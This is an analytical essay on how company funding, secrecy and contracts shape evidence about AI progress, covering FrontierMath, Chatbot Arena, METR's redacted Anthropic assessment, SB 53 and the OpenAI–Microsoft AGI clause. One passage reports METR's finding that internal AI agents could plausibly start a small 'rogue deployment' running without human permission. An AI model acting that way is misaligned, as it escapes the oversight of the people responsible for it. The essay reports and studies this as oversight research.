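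Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise like this. OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without breaking its promise, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

Problems that OpenAI has never seen provide a better check. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, an even harder group of 48 problems, and gave OpenAI access to 28 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and that five of the eight came from the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The success rates were therefore

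$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\% \;\text{ (held back)} \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{28} \approx 11\% \;\text{ (visible to OpenAI)}$$

If access had helped, the second figure should have been higher. Eight successes are too few to rule out a small advantage, and they can't show how o3 got its score in 2024. But by September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6% on a revised Tier 4. It couldn't have reached that score without solving nearly all the problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

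Ordinary mistakes affected the scores more visibly than the funding did. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The benchmark had therefore understated what the models could do for a year and a half. Secrecy may have helped the errors survive, because it stops companies from training on the answers but also stops mathematicians from finding mistakes in them.

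The funding therefore probably did little to distort the results. But it harmed readers of the o3 announcement, who had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the questions.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025, Meta reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model in its announcement of Llama 4, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Meta released a different version to the public.

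In a statement that Willison also quoted, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to please voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. The Decoder reported that the standard version of Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it, though the gaps between models were often small. LeCun, who says he had almost nothing to do with the project, later admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

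*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test unnamed models in private and publish only the scores they liked. In the first three months of 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before choosing one, and Google tested ten. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even when all the models are equally good, because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

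The margins of error in that experiment allow a rough estimate of how much 27 attempts could add. If they are the usual 95% margins, chance moves a score by about 11 points in a typical case (the standard deviation, $\sigma$). For 27 identical models with a true score of $\mu$, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_1, \dots, x_{27})\big] \approx \mu + 2\sigma \approx \mu + 22$$

In practice the versions differ, so the gain can be larger. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gain may be deserved, since choosing the better version is a normal part of developing a product. But the higher score becomes misleading when the company then releases a different version.

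Companies can also improve their scores by training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it. In their experiment, training a model mostly on Arena data, rather than on none, raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. The lead authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has entered its own models in the Arena. That is a reason to check their work, and others can easily repeat the experiment with identical models.

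### One model, two scores

A company can change a headline score without hiding anything. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI must discover the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

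The setup is the software around the model, which can determine what the model sees, which tools it has and how much it remembers between moves. A setup that suits the model better may let it use abilities it already has, so the 100% is a genuine result. It is the more useful figure for judging what the model could do for skilled users, including criminals.

The standard setup is the fairer way to compare companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, according to Mowshowitz, which put it ahead of Astra, whose perfect score came from a different setup. Both of Astra's scores are much better than March's, so the choice of setup affects who appears to be winning far more than how fast AI appears to be improving.

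### The mathematicians' warning

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians told governments not to "believe the hype" and also complained about the influence of company money. A working group of 16 people published the declaration on 2 June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. They argue that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", often without the details other mathematicians need to judge them. They also object to using particular mathematical successes as proof that a commercial product can reason in general.

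Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the declaration, said that laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. He was also uneasy about a video OpenAI had just released, in which Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, praised the research potential of the company's products. Tao also endorsed the declaration, according to HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* (2026), so he evidently saw no contradiction between using the tools and worrying about the companies.

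"Don't believe the hype" was out of date within months as a guide to what AI could do in mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. A government that had discounted the companies' claims about mathematics would have been badly unprepared.

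Commercial motives matter least for claims like these, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the work. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, a difficulty the Leiden authors mention. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof.

The same committee supported a further complaint in the declaration when Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relied. Rodrigo Ochigame, another of the Leiden authors, had raised the same problem after an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In remarks reproduced on the blog Silicon Reckoner, he also objected to closed access and to secrecy about methods and computing resources.

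Access to models also matters for forecasting. A published proof shows that a model can solve one problem, but not how many others it failed to solve or how much the attempts cost. Forecasters need those figures to judge how close AI is to replacing mathematicians, but only the company has them for an unreleased model. The declaration's call for public research laboratories financially independent of industry would help only if those laboratories could use the newest models.

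### What drug trials show about sponsors

Nobody has measured how much sponsorship distorts AI research as a whole. The best comparable evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review covered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding, and it combined their results where the figures allowed.

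| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The effect is substantial, but most of the favourable sponsored results would have been favourable without sponsorship, so a reader should give sponsored studies less weight without ignoring them. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second.

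The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means concealing who receives the treatment. Sponsors may still influence results in ways these checks miss. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, lists several, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and favourable wording in the conclusions. Some of the difference could also have a cause other than bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think work.

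AI has close equivalents to most of these. Adapting a test setup is a design choice, and testing 27 versions and publishing one score is selective reporting. AI test results are easier to distort than drug trial results in one respect, because a developer can train a model on the test.

AI research also has fewer safeguards than medical research. Medicine made trial registration compulsory after scandals such as the one over the diabetes drug Avandia, whose maker paid a $3 billion fine partly for withholding trial results. The Conversation's *Remove industry bias from clinical trials before it’s too late* argues that registration and rules on conflicts of interest have helped, though industry's influence persists. A registered trial leaves a public record even if the company dislikes the result. Chatbot Arena kept no such record of Meta's private tests, so Singh and colleagues want it to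 publish every score permanently.

But outsiders can repeat an AI test far more cheaply than a drug trial. LMArena added the standard version of Maverick within days of the launch, while repeating a large drug trial takes years. Exaggerated claims about a released model should therefore be easier to catch than exaggerated claims about a drug, if the test is available and the company hasn't trained on it. Outsiders can't run these tests on unreleased models, which are often the subject of executives' boldest claims.

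Applying the 1.27 to AI would be a mistake. The Cochrane reviewers could calculate it because medicine has thousands of studies with no company sponsor, but AI has very few independent studies of unreleased models to use for comparison.

### Are nonprofits and academics independent?

People who distrust company research usually want independent bodies to do more research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that governments and philanthropists fund tests outside the frontier laboratories. They name METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND among organisations already doing some of this work. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for FrontierMath. RAND employs Sarma and colleagues, so it could benefit from the funding they recommend. RAND discloses its donors and says they have no influence over its findings. Language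 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted Sarma and colleagues' study, which concerns those companies among others.

Philanthropic money affects research in much the same way as company money. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe will fund people who study catastrophes, and one that worries about discrimination will fund people who study that. Even if every grant holder is honest, the published research as a whole will lean towards what donors care about. An important difference is that donors, unlike companies, usually have no product to sell.

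Most new AI PhDs go into industry, so a PhD student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason not to publish a damaging paper about its models. The Leiden paper adds that tight university budgets push researchers into working with companies on unequal terms.

Academics can also have reasons to play down what AI can do. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who also helped write the Leiden declaration, said that many of the loudest voices on AI and mathematics represent companies with commercial interests. That is true, but mathematicians also have a stake, because their jobs and standing depend on work that AI is starting to do. The declaration would reserve authorship for people and direct public money to new laboratories, where mathematicians would presumably work. LeCun has a company to protect, and his reputation is also at stake because he has said for years that language models are a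 dead end.

Since almost everyone who knows enough to judge AI has some stake in the answer, it is more useful to ask what a funder is able to do. FrontierMath's contract is a good example because its terms are public:

| Power | Did OpenAI have it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| See the questions and answers in advance | Yes, for most problems | Keep some problems back and report those scores separately |
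| Stop the tester from publishing a bad score | No | Put the right to publish in the contract |
| Keep its own involvement secret | Yes, until shortly before the o3 announcement | Name the funder when the benchmark is launched |
| Decide whether other researchers may see the problems | Yes | Give an independent auditor access |
| Offer or withhold future work | Yes, and it commissioned harder problems | Find several funders |

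By this measure, Epoch AI was independent in the most important respect, since OpenAI could not suppress a result. Some outside evaluators have less freedom because the developer can redact their reports. A company's power to award or withhold the next contract is the hardest to remove. A tester that depends on one company for that contract may become more lenient without being told to, and even reading the full current contract would not reveal this.

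## How evidence from inside the companies reaches outsiders

Outsiders learn about a company's unreleased models when the company publishes its results, gives an outside evaluator access or discloses information as the law requires, or when an employee talks.

### What only a developer can see

A company's staff may use a new model for months before customers do, and some models never go on sale. Staff also score these models on internal benchmarks. The company knows how it divides its computing power among training, experiments, safety work and customers, while outsiders can at best estimate the total. It can also see how much of its research is now done by AI systems.

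The last of these matters most for timelines, because AI that speeds up AI research brings every later milestone closer. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years away at twice the pace, and 16 months away at three times the pace. If the pace kept rising, the milestone would be closer still.

Public data can show that AI progress has sped up, but they are poor evidence of why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model might give a single burst of progress, whereas AI that improves AI research could make progress keep accelerating.

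Outsiders may also miss an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise progress at the old rate. He thinks that interpretation doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires direct evidence from inside companies. This is correct, though it is also a convenient view for a company that holds such evidence. Some outsiders say the data would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would expect AGI much sooner if AI had sped up staff far more than he assumes, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect AGI later if the speedup had been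 far smaller.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

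*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

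$$p_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress on AECI from March 2024 to October 2025 with its rate after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

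The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is below the interval. METR offers two explanations, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its trend the better guide to real ability.

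Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old pace on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish, so readers can't reconstruct the judgement from the benchmark figures.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, and the causes simply add up, then

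$$2 = 1 + 0.8 + 0.2$$

and Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share, so the 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

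### From twelve times to twice

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems hard to reconcile with the company improving its models only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her account, models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. AI speeds up only the second. Let $g_C$ be the yearly progress that comes from compute and $g_A$ the yearly progress that comes from algorithms. If total progress doubles while $g_C$ stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

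$$\frac{2(g_A + g_C) - g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

That is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributes equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

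Her result is close to 12, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, because she chose the assumptions and staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

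### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this without the missing details. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing.

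METR never obtained some of the evidence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so readers don't have even its word on how the compute was divided.

METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as its ability to read it correctly.

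Anthropic said the details were missing because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) had gone further and assessed whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction.

The reason has some force, because a competitor that knew which stages of training gained most from AI could reorganise its own research. If rapid progress is dangerous, as Anthropic believes, helping competitors speed up increases the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same information and could give the same reason, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

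Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions and asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the reasons for not publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

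Byrne is right, because Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the material from competitors but not from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that members of Parliament could interpret training data. It could address both concerns by letting a second evaluator study the same evidence and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusions as METR. A more forceful option is a subpoena from the US Congress, which the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed and Mowshowitz supports.

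Some weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra had argued for a stricter standard, under which outsiders could read an evaluator's report and form their own opinion of the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that published evidence lets scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's assessment fell well short of her standard, mainly because of what Anthropic removed.

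### Other terms for evaluators

Companies have agreed to several other arrangements with evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August report. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

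| Arrangement | What the evaluator could examine | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Each company's best internal models and a range of private information | Redact or anonymise information about itself, or leave silently |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research pace | Internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |
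| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A company may choose not to use its powers. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked the whole document.

The pilot was less detailed than the later Anthropic study but covered more companies. Unlike the Anthropic study, it also let METR directly use the best internal models and see their unedited written reasoning. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started one on a small scale, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

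A company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

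METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It deserves credit for admitting this, but an evaluator that works without payment can still depend on companies inviting it back.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR more lasting access. Six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compared these staff members to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

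### What a law could require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties that large frontier developers can't withdraw from. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers unreleased models too, because developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

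SB 53 does not require a company to report how much AI has sped up its research. A developer that doubled its pace would have to disclose this only if it treated the speed-up as part of a catastrophic risk. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators could still find it later.

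A law about research speed would have to name the figures to report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March paper from the research organisation GovAI, propose fourteen metrics. They argue that benchmark scores, the main evidence available, may not reflect how AI performs in real research and say little about whether people can still oversee it. Several of their metrics use records that a company could already have:

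| Metric | What it could help to show | Who could start collecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Distribution of compute | What the company gives priority to | Companies, governments, or outsiders by estimate |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines | Companies and governments |
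| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Companies, with time-tracking tools from outsiders |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | Companies and governments |
| AI subversion incidents | Whether AI systems act against the people overseeing them | Companies and governments |

No single metric is enough. The capital share, for example, would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the metrics together. They would worry if a company gave AI more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. They also recommend measuring safety research separately, because AI may speed it up less than capabilities research.

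The METR study used versions of several of these metrics, including headcount and staff surveys. The check Anthropic dropped was on how compute was distributed.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That would answer much of Anthropic's objection, since a competitor could learn little from an average. But an average can also hide the company that matters most. If four developers are moving at 1.2 times their old pace and a fifth at 3 times, the average is

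$$\frac{4 \times 1.2 + 3}{5} = 1.56$$

and the public would have no idea that one of them had tripled its speed. The officials who collected the figures would know, which is the main advantage of compulsory reporting over averages alone.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Staff can reveal what their company leaves out. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company does not break the law by making faster progress than the public realises. SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators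 under this protection.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the omission matters. On 9 October the company announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

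The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the investigation and the messages it concerned. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month supports its claim that it doesn't object to working with METR. The agreement would also make sense if OpenAI wanted to replace informal conversations with a channel whose limits it had negotiated.

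Employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose will probably tell evaluators less. That would weaken studies like the one at Anthropic, in which METR relied on staff to explain the data.

### Exxon's private forecasts

The oil company Exxon is the best-documented case of a company publicly contradicting its own accurate private forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined every available warming projection that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63% to 83% of the projections, depending on the scoring method, were consistent with the warming that followed. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was about right.

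Meanwhile the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. The projections show that a company's internal research can remain sound even when commercial interests distort what its leaders say. This is a good reason to ask AI companies for the forecasts their own researchers use.

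The comparison with AI fails because Exxon played down a danger, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly predicted rapid progress and called for a slower pace. Anthropic also says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. In the nearest equivalent, which is much milder, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, when the central estimate in its private report was just below 2, according to Brinsa. The public statement was accurate but less informative than the private figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models had by then plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

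Secrecy at AI companies also deprives outsiders of more than Exxon's did. University and government researchers had their own climate models, and Supran and colleagues found that these projected about the same warming as Exxon's. Governments could therefore get a good forecast without Exxon's work. By contrast, no university can measure how much an unreleased model speeds up research at Anthropic.

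Finally, we know that Exxon's scientists were right because their projections match the temperature records of the decades since. AI companies' internal forecasts haven't been tested this way, and they could be as wrong as anyone else's. They can be checked only if someone records them before the outcome is known. Journalists revealed many of Exxon's internal documents in 2015, almost forty years after the first projections. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts within months, but those forecasts are among the material that Anthropic redacted.

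## When declaring a milestone has contractual or legal effects

AI companies can keep most of their internal forecasts private, but a contract, safety policy or share prospectus can oblige them to say whether a milestone has arrived. In each case, somebody defines the milestone, somebody has the power to declare that it has been reached, and somebody else may check. Because the declaration has a consequence, each party has a reason to want it early or late.

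Building contracts create the same conflict. The builder receives the last payment on completion and so wants to call the house finished, while the buyer wants to withhold the money until the builder fixes any leaks in the roof. They can appoint a surveyor, who is allowed to inspect the whole house and knows what standard the roof should meet. People who check AI milestones usually lack full access, an agreed standard, or both.

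### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI gave its own nonprofit board the job of deciding when a system qualified.

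The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without handing over its most powerful future systems. Microsoft risked little by accepting it while AGI looked distant. Once OpenAI's products began to sell, the clause became a threat to Microsoft, because OpenAI could declare AGI and would gain from doing so. A court would have struggled to overrule that declaration, since the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't settle whether physical jobs count or how many jobs make up "most".

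OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, whose returns were capped at about $100 billion in total. Under this definition, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate that much.

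The $100 billion profit test protected Microsoft, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a popular product of modest ability could pass it. The test also left room for argument because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits. The companies could still disagree about whether a system that had earned $20 billion was able to earn $100 billion.

### The panel that never ruled

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's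 access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run out in 2030.

Both companies gained from the new terms. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% worth $135 billion, a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and the freedom to pursue AGI on its own. OpenAI won Microsoft's support for the conversion, which lifted an important limit on its ability to raise money, according to Fortune. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the conversion and did not oppose it. But the companies left it to OpenAI and a private panel to decide when AGI had arrived, with no role for any public official.

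The revenue share shows how much money could depend on the panel's answer. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, an invented figure, it would save $10 billion for each year sooner that a verified declaration came. Microsoft would lose the same amount, although it could recover up to $2.7 billion through a rise in the value of its 27% stake in OpenAI.

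OpenAI also had reasons to wait. If the panel rejected its declaration, it would look foolish, and if the panel agreed, governments would have a strong reason to regulate it.

These terms were in force when Jensen Huang said on a podcast in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI." His remark did not stop any payments, because only a declaration by OpenAI had effect under the contract.

OpenAI never declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify. In its October announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them or which definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced another agreement, which ended the panel's role after six months. Under this agreement, OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison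 concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | On any cloud |

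Microsoft gave up exclusivity. In return, OpenAI can no longer end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI can sell in more places, and the amount it will owe Microsoft is capped.

The two companies had made the question of AGI irrelevant by using a fixed date, the end of 2030, which no panel has to verify. Dates are a sensible way to divide revenue, but they would be a poor basis for a safety rule because the danger from a model depends on what it can do.

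### Anthropic's test for doubled progress

Anthropic ties its safety duties to abilities, in a voluntary policy that it writes, applies and revises itself. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat it as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

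1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI capabilities.
2. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

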